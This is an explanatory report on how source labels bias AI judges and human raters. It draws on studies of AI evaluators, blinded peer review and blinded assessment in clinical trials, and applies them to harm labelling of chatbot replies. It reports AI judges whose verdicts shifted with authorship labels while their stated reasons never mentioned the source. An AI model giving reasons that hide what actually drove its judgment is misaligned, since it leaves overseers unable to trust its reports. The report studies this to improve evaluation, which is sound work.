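*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) found that source labels swayed AI judges more than people. The study took 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and paired each with a GPT-4 version in the same style. In each pair, 556 people and 13 AI models chose the passage that better fitted the style. The models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels, which presented GPT-4's passage as human-written. People chose it 55.3%, 47.8% and 61.5% of the time, respectively.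 Changing from correct to swapped labels multiplied the odds of choosing GPT-4's passage by 4.2 for the models and by 1.75 for people, and each of the 13 models showed a larger effect than the human average.

In the fallacy experiment, people were much more forgiving of bad arguments labelled as human. But when Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, no two labels produced significantly different ratings of logical accuracy. All three models rated fallacious comments below sound ones under every label. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to act as expert evaluators, did not change the result.

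In the health experiment, people and models both trusted answers more when they were labelled as human-written. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired health questions with answers from professionals or from GPT-4o and labelled each answer "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated". The 40 human participants trusted answers with the human label slightly more (3.80 against 3.67). All eight models also trusted answers with that label more, and most of their differences were significant. Yet both groups gave higher scores to the answers GPT-4o had written, whatever the label, so the AI label counted against the text they preferred, as it did with the break-up advice.

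Sun and colleagues also compared attention in people and models. Eye-tracking showed that people looked more at the label when it was "Human" and more at the answer when the label was "AI". In six open-weight models, the researchers measured attention weights, the numbers that control how much each part of the prompt contributes to the next computation. Per word, the label received more weight than the answer, especially when it was "Human". But a meaningless placeholder, "[TAG]", received the most weight of all, so attention can't be a direct measure of trust, and these results don't show that the models relied on the label as people did.

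### Why the comparisons disagree

The task explains much of the difference between the fallacy and health results. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in both experiments, so the difference can't come only from one team having used newer models. Judges can identify a fallacy from the argument alone, but trust is partly a judgment about the source, and someone who knows little about medicine has reason to ask who is giving the advice. Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments of fallacies were also steady across labels, but *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) found that human and AI labels shifted its choices between short stories by 22 percentage points and its choices between explanatory answers by only 6.

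A clear rule doesn't always protect judges from the influence of labels, though. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt contained nine. When the labels were swapped, people chose the faulty version less often (18% against 39% with correct labels), but the AI judges chose it far more often (64% against 29%). Each percentage is based on fewer than 40 choices. Still, language models of that period were known to be poor at checking individual letters, while people often miss fallacies. Perhaps judges rely on the label when they can't easily check the work themselves. That would be a problem for safety ratings, where the hard cases matter most.

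The format of the question may also exaggerate the difference. Haverals and Martin had judges choose between two passages with contrasting labels, and a slight bias toward one label can reverse that choice. Nahar and colleagues had judges rate each comment separately, so the same bias might have moved the average rating by a fraction of a point.

Haverals and Martin worried that the label "Human-written, by Queneau" carried a famous author's prestige, so they reran the test on AI judges with "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human", and then with "AI-authored" against "Human-authored". The bias remained about as large each time. Simply labeling the text as human or AI was therefore enough to produce the bias in that task, though it had barely affected agreement with political statements. Adding a fact about the author can have a larger effect. In Marioriyad and colleagues'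 test on explanatory answers, the label "human expert" gave an advantage of 18 percentage points over "unknown source" with GPT-4o, compared with 7 for a plain human label.

Model generation is harder to assess, because the experiments with newer models also used different tasks. Newer versions or model families have replaced most of the judges:

| Experiment | AI judges | Superseded by December 2026 |
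|---|---|---|
| Germani and Spitale | o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2, Mistral | All |
| Marioriyad and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Both |
| Haverals and Martin | 13 models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick | All three named here |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and four open-weight models | All four named here |
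| Nahar and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All |
| Chae and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Qwen3.6-Plus and five open-weight models | All five named here |
| Popov | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol, by GPT-6.2 Sol |

Newer models aren't necessarily less biased, although the oldest judge in the literary experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was the most biased and Popov's recent models showed small average shifts. Popov's cue was a file name, which is weaker than an explicit label, and Chae and colleagues found clear label effects in models only a few months older than Popov's. Greater capability doesn't reliably reduce bias either. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) added invented CVs or famous names to abstracts and found that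 these cues affected the smaller of their four models less than the larger ones. They suggest that a model with more knowledge of the world may also have more knowledge of who is prestigious. Their four models, which included Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old too.

### What judges give as their reasons

Marioriyad and colleagues tested whether a developer could detect a label effect by reading an AI judge's explanations of its choices. They used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. The texts were 100 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. The researchers added a sentence about the source of each text, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author," and asked the judge to choose the better text and give a brief reason. They then swapped the labels and asked again.

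GPT-4o chose the first story in 78% of pairs when that story was labeled human and the other AI, and in 62% when the labels were swapped. For the Reddit answers, the difference was only four verdicts in 100, which could be noise. The judges' reasons cited clarity, fluency and completeness but never the source, under any label, so someone who read only the reasons would have found no sign that the labels mattered. The instructions may have encouraged the judges to leave out the source, since the prompt for the Reddit answers told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, and the required format put the verdict before the reason.

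When a label changes a judge's verdict, it can also change the judge's reasons. Haverals and Martin ran a larger version of their experiment in which 14 models judged passages written by all 14. They compared what each judge wrote about the same two passages under correct and swapped labels. The choice reversed in 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons, and in 96% of those reversals, at least one criterion that had favoured one passage now favoured the other. For example, with correct labels, judges praised the heavy phonetic spelling in Queneau's Cockney version for its authenticity. When the same version was labelled as AI-written, Claude Sonnet 4 called it "nearly incomprehensible". Either comment, read alone, would look like a reasonable literary opinion.

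AI judges' explanations sometimes mention the source. In its explanations, Deepseek Reasoner based its verdicts on what a Chinese person ought to think, and a reviewer could have spotted the problem from one example. Reading explanations is therefore worth doing, but it will catch only the effects that they mention.

A more reliable check is to change the label and score the same cases again. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of Germani and Spitale's work, recommends running each question once with the source and once without. None of these experiments asked AI judges about harm, so a safety team would need to run its own test, scoring the same replies as "Model A", as "Model B" and with no name. The team would need a varied set of replies, because opposite shifts on different texts can cancel out in an average. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since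 Popov paid about $36 for the 10,944 scores in the first experiment.

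## What happened when peer reviewers could not see author names?

For decades, some scientific journals and conferences have hidden authors' names from the experts who advise them on which papers to publish. In single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither side knows. Comparing the two shows how a source cue affects expert judgment when, as with harm labels, nobody has an answer key. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews 52 experiments on peer review, about 18 of them on blinding. Boudreau notes that reviewers seldom repeat a paper's analysis. They judge whether it is plausible and rigorous and predict how much it will matter, which may take years to become clear. Two competent reviewers can therefore disagree without either being mistaken, as can two raters who give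 the reply to the girl a 2 and a 6. For the same reason, an experiment can show that a name changed a recommendation, but not which recommendation was right.

### One paper, two names

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a finance paper by two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith had won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute. No draft was online, so reviewers couldn't find a withheld name by searching for the paper.

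A finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper and received 534 reports. The researchers randomly varied whether reviewers saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. Some invitations also named the author, which could have influenced who agreed to review. The main comparison therefore covers only the 313 reviewers whose invitations named nobody:

| Name on the paper | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
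|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

Compared with no name, Inoua's name roughly doubled the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection, and Smith's cut them to about a third. More experienced reviewers were no less affected. Smith's name also raised the ratings on all six standard questions about the paper, even the one about whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises ratings of particular qualities. A safety team that asks separately about harm, honesty and tone could have the same problem, because scores that all favour Model B may reflect a single general impression.

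Names also affected who agreed to review. Among researchers who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Those who agreed to review knowing that Inoua was the author gave milder reviews than those who first saw the name on the manuscript. When this self-selection was included, Inoua's disadvantage compared with full anonymity was no longer statistically significant. A labelling platform that lets raters choose their tasks could have a similar problem if the task description names the model.

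The experiment used only one paper and two authors who differed greatly in prominence. Boudreau also warns that an author's traits tend to occur together. The two names may have suggested different nationalities as well as different levels of fame, so prominence may not explain the whole gap.

### Famous authors and rich countries

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment on a more typical range of papers, at a web-search conference. The researchers randomly split the conference's reviewers into two groups and showed authors' names and institutions to only one. Nearly all of the 500 papers received two reviews from each group. The researchers estimated each paper's quality from the blinded reviews, then checked whether reviewers who saw the names rated it more favourably than that estimate predicted.

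Reviewers who could not see author names favoured well-known authors and institutions less than reviewers who could. Among those who saw the names, the odds of a positive recommendation were 1.63 times as high if a paper had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it came from a top university, and 2.10 times as high if it came from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook. Yet the two groups' average scores hardly differed. As with AI judges, shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the average.

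These odds ratios may be too high. The scores of two blinded reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so their reviews are a rough guide to quality. If famous authors write better papers, some of the apparent favouritism may reflect quality that the blinded reviews missed. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw the names favoured papers from top institutions. Blinded and unblinded reviewers may therefore have differed in how much a given paper interested them.

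Between 2019 and 2022, the journal *Functional Ecology* had all authors submit anonymized manuscripts, then put the names back on a random half, so it didn't need to estimate the papers' quality to compare the two groups. Of 3,739 submissions, 1,432 went to reviewers. Charles Fox and two colleagues report in *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2023) that blinded papers received lower ratings on average and fewer invitations to revise or resubmit. Authors in richer countries, and in countries with better English, did much better than others when reviewers saw their names, but about as well as others when reviewers didn't. Authors in poorer countries did about equally well either way, so showing names seems to have helped some authors without hurting others.

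Hiding names from the ecology reviewers made no difference to the gap between men and women. WSDM's result on gender was less clear, with an odds ratio of 0.78 for papers with a female author, which was not statistically significant. The ecologists favoured rich countries without favouring men, so a labelling team that finds no bias from one cue about a case's source shouldn't assume that its raters ignore other cues.

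At *Functional Ecology*, about 60% of reviewers knew or suspected who the anonymized authors were, and 90% of their guesses were at least partly right, Fox (2023) reports in *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias*. Hiding the names still made a difference. It also made people more willing to review, whereas in the finance experiment a famous name had attracted reviewers. The British Ecological Society, which publishes the journal, announced in *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial* that it would make double-blind review mandatory across its journals.

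Hilda Bastian was less convinced, and reports finding no protocol that set out the analyses in advance in *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review*, a post on a blog run by the publisher PLOS. All three researchers were editors of the journal, which also published their results. Their main analyses count an invitation to revise and a rejection that allows resubmission as equally successful, although few authors would. One of the results on prestige was statistically significant only when the two outcomes were combined. The researchers also didn't follow papers beyond the first-round decision, so we don't know whether blinding changed what the journal published. Bastian still concludes that hiding names appeared to reduce prestige bias at that stage, by an uncertain amount. Most of the nine earlier randomized trials on Bastian's list found no effect, though some had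 measured review quality instead of bias.

### When the rules change for everyone

The effect of blinding is harder to isolate when an organization changes its rules for everyone at once. After the journal *Behavioral Ecology* adopted double-blind review in 2001, its share of papers with female first authors rose. But Tomkins and colleagues point out that the share rose similarly at comparable journals that had kept single-blind review.

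*Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) analysed 5,027 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that switched to double-blind review in 2018. Papers by the most-cited third of authors scored lower in 2018 than in 2017, while scores for the other two-thirds didn't change significantly. Acceptance decisions didn't change significantly either, probably because many of the top authors' papers were good enough to get in anyway. A simpler test, which assumed that scores rise in a straight line with prestige, showed no effect of blinding.

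Scores were stable between 2018 and 2019, both double-blind years, so a steady downward trend probably doesn't explain the drop. But something else may have changed in 2018, such as the reviewers or the quality of the submissions. In 2020, ICLR reduced its rating scale from ten points to four, and prestige became a weaker predictor of acceptance. A coarser scale may leave less room for a slight preference to affect a score, but this is also a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain the result.

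Reviewers for ICLR, a machine learning conference, disagreed with each other more after it hid authors' names. Researchers who studied the change suggest that well-known names had given reviewers a shared cue. If so, blinding can make raters' judgments more independent while lowering their agreement, and a manager who looked only at kappa, a measure of agreement, might wrongly abandon blinding.

Between November 2020 and December 2021, 49 of the 57 journals at IOP Publishing, which specializes in physics, began encouraging authors to remove their names, on different dates. *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities* (Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2023) used 156,015 submissions to compare changes at journals that had adopted the policy with changes over the same months at journals that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends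 that affect all the journals alike, but not the effect of something else that happened at a journal just as it adopted the policy. Random assignment would have been stronger for that reason.

Among first authors with no previous citations, the policy raised the chance of a positive review by 2.4 percentage points and the chance of acceptance by 5.6 points. For those with 1 to 100 citations, the chances fell by 1.8 and 4.6 points. The estimated declines for authors with more than 100 citations were smaller and not statistically significant. Only 22% of papers submitted under the policy were anonymous, so these figures measure the effect of asking authors to remove their names, which is probably smaller than the effect of removing them.

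### Authors who prefer to be named

A weakness of voluntary blinding is that the people who benefit from being named can decline it. Smirnova and colleagues recount that when Nature's publisher offered authors the choice at 25 journals, only 12% chose double-blind review. The share was 4% at the most prestigious institutions and 13% at the least prestigious. If this pattern became well known, reviewers could take a missing name as a sign that the author had no reputation. The journals accepted 25% of the double-blind papers and 44% of the others, but because authors chose which type of review they received, the two groups of papers may have differed in quality.

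Fox expects optional blinding to do little, because authors from rich countries are the least likely to choose it. The IOP results are more encouraging, since 19% of even the most-cited authors removed their names. Authors in the United States and Germany did so more often than authors in China and India, although their names probably helped them more. The policy may have worked partly because authors didn't know how much their names helped them, in which case publicity about prestige bias could weaken it.

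A leaderboard for AI models would have the same problem if each company could choose whether raters saw its model's name, because the companies with the best reputations would have the most reason to show it. The organizers should set one rule for every model.

### Were the blinded judgments better?

Hiding names can reduce favouritism without making reviews more accurate. Boudreau describes a 1998 study in which researchers working with the medical journal *BMJ* planted eight errors in a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded mentioned about two of the errors on average, whether or not they knew who the authors were. But hiding the names roughly halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection.

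An orthopaedics journal found the opposite effect on recommendations in a test using a fabricated manuscript attributed to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. According to HealthDay's *Reviewers more likely to accept single blind manuscripts*, 87% of the reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who didn't. Again, the two groups found similar numbers of errors.

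Planted errors are the closest thing peer review has to questions with known answers. In both experiments, author names had no measurable effect on how many of these errors reviewers found, but did affect their overall verdicts. Labelling teams often mix in test cases with known answers to check their raters. Raters could do equally well on those cases whether or not they see the model's name, and the name could still affect their scores on cases that call for a judgment about harm.

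The two experiments also show that blinding can make reviewers either kinder or harsher. In an experiment with about 1,500 submissions, the *American Economic Review* accepted 10.6% under double-blind review and 14.1% under single-blind. The direction may depend on whose names are hidden.

In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025) compared reviews of 530 abstracts submitted to a conference on decision-making and looked at what happened to the work afterwards. Each abstract received at least three single-blind and three double-blind reviews. Reviewers who saw the names gave higher scores to abstracts with senior coauthors, and lower scores to Asian first authors than to white ones. The results on gender were mixed. Male first authors scored slightly higher under both systems, especially when names were hidden, but hiding names lowered the scores of abstracts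 with a larger share of male coauthors.

Observers then attended the 108 talks that the conference had accepted. Neither set of review scores predicted the quality of a talk, the size of its audience or the number of questions. All of these talks had scored well, which made differences between them hard to predict. But across all 530 submissions, the two sets of scores predicted eventual publication about equally well. If seeing names had helped reviewers recognize good work, the single-blind scores should have predicted publication better.

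Disagreement between reviewers affected the rankings more than blinding did. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions under one system were also top-rated under the other, and rankings were similarly unstable within each system. "Our biggest surprise was the noise," Pleskac said in INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025). Adding reviewers reduces noise because their individual quirks tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove a preference for senior authors that most reviewers share. A labelling team may therefore need several raters per case as well as blinding.

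### From papers to chatbot replies

The size of the effect in AI labelling probably depends on how much raters know about the models. Reviewers work in small fields, so many who saw Smith's name would have known Smith's earlier work, and ecologists could sometimes recognize an author from the species or the study site. A crowdworker who has never heard of Model B has little reason to react to its name, while an employee who has read thousands of its replies may have firm expectations. The experiments with prestigious authors are therefore a better guide to how raters respond to famous AI companies than to unfamiliar version numbers.

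Journals can also tolerate a general change in strictness more easily than safety teams can. If blinding makes all reviewers slightly harsher, editors can accept lower scores and publish the same papers. But if a company blocks every reply that scores above 5 for harm, a half-point shift in all scores changes which replies its users see.

Peer review offers less guidance on facts about the user, such as the girl's age, which can be relevant to the task, unlike an author's fame. Even when a fact is relevant, showing it to raters may not be enough. In one experiment that Boudreau describes, a journal told some reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest. Reviewers said such conflicts were important and they could correct for them, but the information didn't change their ratings. Raters who see that the user is 16 may likewise need instructions on how her age should affect the score.

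## How far do unblinded assessors shift the results of clinical trials?

*Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) defines outcome assessment as giving each participant in a clinical trial an outcome value. The assessor may read a blood-pressure monitor, rate a patient's depression or decide whether a patient has had a heart attack. An assessor who knows which patients received the new treatment may see the improvement they hope for, which researchers call observer bias.

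Unblinded assessors have little room to shift an outcome like death from any cause, the standard example of an objective outcome. An outcome is subjective to the extent that it depends on the assessor's judgment. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, graded subjectivity from 1 to 3, giving heart rate a 1, infection of a surgical wound a 2 and a score on the Hamilton depression scale a 3. A harm label seems closest to the depression score, so trials with subjective outcomes may show how knowing a case's source affects annotators' labels.

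### The same patients, judged twice

Researchers can measure observer bias by having a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients in the same trial. This is safer than comparing trials that had blinded assessors with trials of similar treatments that didn't, because trials with blinded assessors also tend to be more careful in other ways, which could explain a difference in results.

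Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, analysed 21 trials, covering 4,391 patients, that had both blinded and unblinded assessors. The outcomes were yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a wound had healed, and most were subjective. For each trial, the researchers calculated the odds ratio for treatment failure from each assessor's verdicts, then divided the unblinded result by the blinded one. A ratio of odds ratios below 1 means the unblinded assessors judged the new treatment more favourably than the blinded ones did. The average was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96).

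To see what 0.64 means, suppose blinded assessors count 50 failures among 100 patients on the old treatment and 40 among 100 on the new one. The odds of failure are 1 and 0.67, so the odds ratio is 0.67. Unblinded assessors with the average bias would get 0.67 × 0.64, or about 0.43. If they also counted 50 failures on the old treatment, they would count about 30 on the new one. The apparent benefit would double, from 10 fewer failures per 100 patients to 20.

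In the real trials, unblinded assessors were more lenient than blinded assessors towards both groups, counting 35% fewer failures among patients on the new treatment and 18% fewer among the others. A trial measures the difference between its groups, so leniency towards both partly cancels out. It would not cancel out in a count of Model B's harmful replies.

In the typical trial, changing the unblinded assessment of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. In one multiple sclerosis trial, with a ratio of 0.81, changing two of 140 assessments would have been enough. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, so most of their disagreements must have offset one another. A labelling team that compares blinded with unblinded raters should therefore check which models the disagreements favour, because there can be serious bias even when raters agree on most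 cases.

Individual trials varied widely around the average, from 0.02 to 14.4. The highest figure came from a trial comparing oral and intravenous versions of a drug for an eye infection. Its unblinded assessors favoured the intravenous version, the control treatment, perhaps because they trusted it more. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using 0.64 to correct the results of other trials, because nobody can safely predict the size or even the direction of the bias in a particular trial.

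These comparisons have weaknesses too, because the two assessments in every trial differed in at least one way besides blinding that might matter. For example, a nurse might have judged a photograph of a wound that a surgeon had seen in person, so the two would have had different information as well as different expectations. The researchers found no clear sign that such differences had affected the results, but with only 21 trials they could easily have missed an effect. In the 12 trials with the most detailed data, the average ratio was milder, at 0.76.

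### A disagreement between methods

*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reviews the research on blinding up to 2015. In four pooled studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes, unblinded assessment made almost no difference on average, with a ratio of 1.01. For subjective outcomes alone, the paper reports the 0.64 ratio for yes-or-no judgments and a difference of −0.23 standard deviations for ratings on a scale. On a seven-point harm scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, a bias of 0.23 standard deviations would change the gap between Model A and Model B by about a third of a point.

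The gap between the subjective and objective figures could reflect either the type of outcome or the method, so it doesn't show that observer bias affects only subjective outcomes. The 1.01 for objective outcomes came from comparing different trials, whereas each subjective figure came from a single review of trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome.

The 2020 MetaBLIND study by Moustgaard and colleagues helps separate the two explanations because it compared different trials with subjective outcomes. Its analysis of assessors covered 397 trials, grouped into 46 meta-analyses so that each comparison stayed within one medical question. The average ratio was again 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18. Hróbjartsson was also the senior author of this study, and the team had not expected the result.

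Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that blinding may matter less than most researchers believe, or that comparing different trials may hide its effect. Pragmatic trials, which test treatments under ordinary conditions, may use blinding less often and also find smaller benefits, which could offset any exaggeration by unblinded assessors. Some supposedly blinded assessors may also have learned which treatment patients received. But trials without blinding tend to have other flaws that inflate results, which should have made the effect of not blinding look larger than it was.

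A larger synthesis did not settle the matter. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled results from 47 studies and rated how certain each conclusion was. A high rating means confidence that an estimate is close to the truth, and a low one means that the truth may be substantially different. The table sets their estimates for yes-or-no outcomes beside the earlier ones:

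| Review | Comparison | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Within trials, mostly subjective outcomes | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) | Not rated |
| Page and colleagues | Between trials, all outcomes | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) | Not rated |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Between trials, subjective outcomes | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) | Not rated |
| Pitre and colleagues | Within trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) | Moderate |
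| Pitre and colleagues | Between trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) | Low |
| Pitre and colleagues | Between trials, adjusted for other differences | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) | Very low |

The adjusted estimate comes from one study with the same 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials as MetaBLIND, so it isn't independent support for MetaBLIND's result. Pitre and colleagues gave the within-trial estimate only a moderate rating because the bias might be slightly too small to matter. They counted it as big enough to matter at a ratio of 0.90 or lower, and the interval runs up to 0.92.

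In *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) concluded with high certainty from 41 studies that unblinded assessors exaggerate treatment effects on subjective outcomes, with a ratio of 0.69. They considered the effect on other outcomes uncertain.

The within-trial results deserve more weight because they compare assessments of the same patients, which leaves fewer other explanations for any difference. They are strong evidence that unblinded assessors have distorted some trials. The size of the distortion in an ordinary trial is much less clear, since few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and those that do may be unusual.

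### How trials keep assessors blind

In trials of talking therapies, patients and therapists know the treatment, so blinding the assessor is often the only option left. O’Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, reviewed 52 such trials from leading psychiatry journals. Of these, 44 reported blinded assessors, but only 27 of the 44 explained how they had kept them blind. Their methods fell into six groups:

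| Method | Trials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent patients from revealing the treatment | 16 | Remind them at each assessment not to mention it |
| Track failures of blinding | 12 | Have assessors record when they learn a patient's treatment |
| Restore blinding after a failure | 11 | Bring in a new assessor for later assessments |
| Control talk within the team | 9 | Have assessors leave meetings before others discuss treatment |
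| Separate staff roles | 8 | Have someone else tell patients which treatment they will get |
| Restrict records | 6 | Keep treatment information in a separate database |

Eleven of the 27 trials reported only one method of keeping assessors blind, and only two reported all six. A single precaution can easily fail. A patient who has promised not to mention therapy may still use ideas learned there, and an assessor who shares a building with the therapists may see the patient arrive for a session. In one of the most thorough trials, researchers planned room bookings with such encounters in mind. Some teams also asked assessors to guess each patient's treatment, but this check is disputed because a good recovery can itself influence the guess.

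A labelling project could adapt most of these methods. It could keep model names in a database that raters cannot open, and leave them out of the chat channel where raters discuss hard cases. If a rater learns that a batch came from Model B, someone else can label the rest. In trials, staff can also cut any mention of treatment from recordings and have a blinded assessor score the edited version. Model replies are already text, so having a second rater score them costs much less than examining a patient again.

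Kahan and colleagues examined 125 trials published in 2010 in which at least some of those involved knew the treatment and someone had to assess the main outcome. Only 26% reported that the assessor was blinded, and 51% did not report whether the assessor was blinded. Among trials whose assessor had no other role in the patients' care, 71% reported blinding, compared with 24% of those in which a doctor or carer assessed the outcome. This is a reason for a company to use raters from outside the team that built the model, because they have fewer chances to learn which model they are judging.

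Even a blinded assessor can be influenced by someone else's bias. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* (Kahan, Cro and colleagues, 2014) describes a blinded committee that reads a summary to decide whether a patient suffered a side effect. If the writer of the summary knew the treatment, they may have overstated or understated the symptoms, and the committee could not tell. Likewise, hiding Model B's name from raters achieves little if an engineer who knows the name chooses which parts of a long conversation they will read.

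When trial designers can't blind the assessors, they can leave them less to judge. In a trial of blood transfusions for internal bleeding, every doctor in a hospital knew the hospital's policy, so the researchers counted a patient as bleeding again only if an internal examination, surgery or a scan showed active bleeding. They disregarded symptoms such as vomiting blood. Another trial measured whether patients needed more fluid drained from around a lung. If an X-ray showed fluid filling at least a third of the space, the patient's own doctor alone could order the procedure. Otherwise, that doctor had to agree with a blinded colleague, and the blinded chief investigator settled any dispute.

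Narrowing the question can exclude relevant cases. The bleeding trial may have missed a few patients who were too ill to be examined. Replacing "Is this reply harmful?" with "Does this reply advise ending contact?" would leave raters less room to favour Model B, but a reply can harm the girl without giving that advice. Adding a blinded second rater for borderline cases avoids this problem because the question stays the same.

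### Is a harm label like a subjective outcome?

Assessing clinical outcomes and labelling harm both depend on judgment, and in both an assessor may hope or expect that one treatment or model will do better. In the experiments on relationship advice and peer review, a label or a name changed people's ratings, which makes it more plausible that knowing the source also affects harm labels. Knowing that Model B wrote a reply is no more a reason to call it harmless than knowing that a patient took the new drug is a reason to call an open wound healed.

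However, the claim that bias is greater for more subjective outcomes is less well supported than its popularity suggests. In the 2012 review, the average ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but the trend was not statistically significant and none of the outcomes was clearly objective. MetaBLIND's ratios for low, moderate and high subjectivity were 0.94, 1.05 and 1.10, which is, if anything, the opposite trend. We therefore can't infer the size of a source effect from how value-laden a label is.

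Clinical trials also differ from annotation in what counts as an error. Two assessors of a wound are both trying to describe its actual condition, so when only one of them knows the treatment, it is reasonable to trust the other. But two raters who disagree about harm may see the same facts and apply different norms. Some provenance, such as the girl's age, is also relevant to the label, so raters who know it may be more accurate.

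A labelling team can run the within-trial comparison on its own replies, judging them with and without the model's name, instead of relying on the analogy with clinical trials. The comparison needs a large sample. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against validating unblinded results by blinding the assessment of only a small sample of patients, because such a check has too little statistical power. If the bias comes from 3% of cases, a sample of 100 replies would contain about three of them.

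## When does hiding the source make a label less accurate?

Blinding makes some labels less accurate, so the blinded verdict can't always be the standard, as it can when trial researchers assess a wound. For example, the reply's likely effect on the girl who asked about her father depends on her age and situation, which an annotator blinded to the source may not know.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give an example in which the rater has even less information. An unknown adult writes "don't tell your mum about our chats" to a 13-year-old. The child's older sibling sends the same words about a surprise present. The adult is trying to isolate the child, a common part of grooming, while the sibling is doing nothing wrong. A rater who sees only the message has to give both the same label, and one of the labels will be wrong. Hiring more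 raters or writing better guidelines won't help, because the missing information isn't in the text.

Some other labels depend on the speaker in the same way. People sometimes use a slur against their own group to express pride or solidarity, which linguists call reclamation, but the same word from an outsider is usually an insult. "I'm sorry I hurt you" is an apology only if the speaker did the hurting, so a rater can't judge its sincerity without knowing who wrote it. In all these cases the speaker or listener is part of what the rater is judging. Hiding everything would therefore make these labels less accurate, but these cases give no reason to show raters the name "Model B".

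### Telling raters about dialect

The best-known evidence against hiding all provenance concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two large collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for toxic language. In both, tweets with features of AAE were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive". A classifier trained on one collection wrongly marked 46% of that collection's inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of its inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English.

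These figures don't prove that the crowdworkers were biased, since the AAE tweets in the collections may really have been more offensive. One team had found its tweets by searching for terms from a hate-speech database. So Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One group of workers saw only the tweets. A second also saw each tweet's dialect, as estimated by software, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race, for example that an African American had probably written an AAE tweet. Each tweet received five ratings in each condition. Workers said whether it was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone, and the researchers counted "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. These are the results for the AAE tweets:

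| What workers were told | Offensive to anyone (mean) | Answered "yes" for anyone | Offensive to the worker (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 42.5% | 0.33 |
| Dialect | 0.44 | 33.1% | 0.30 |
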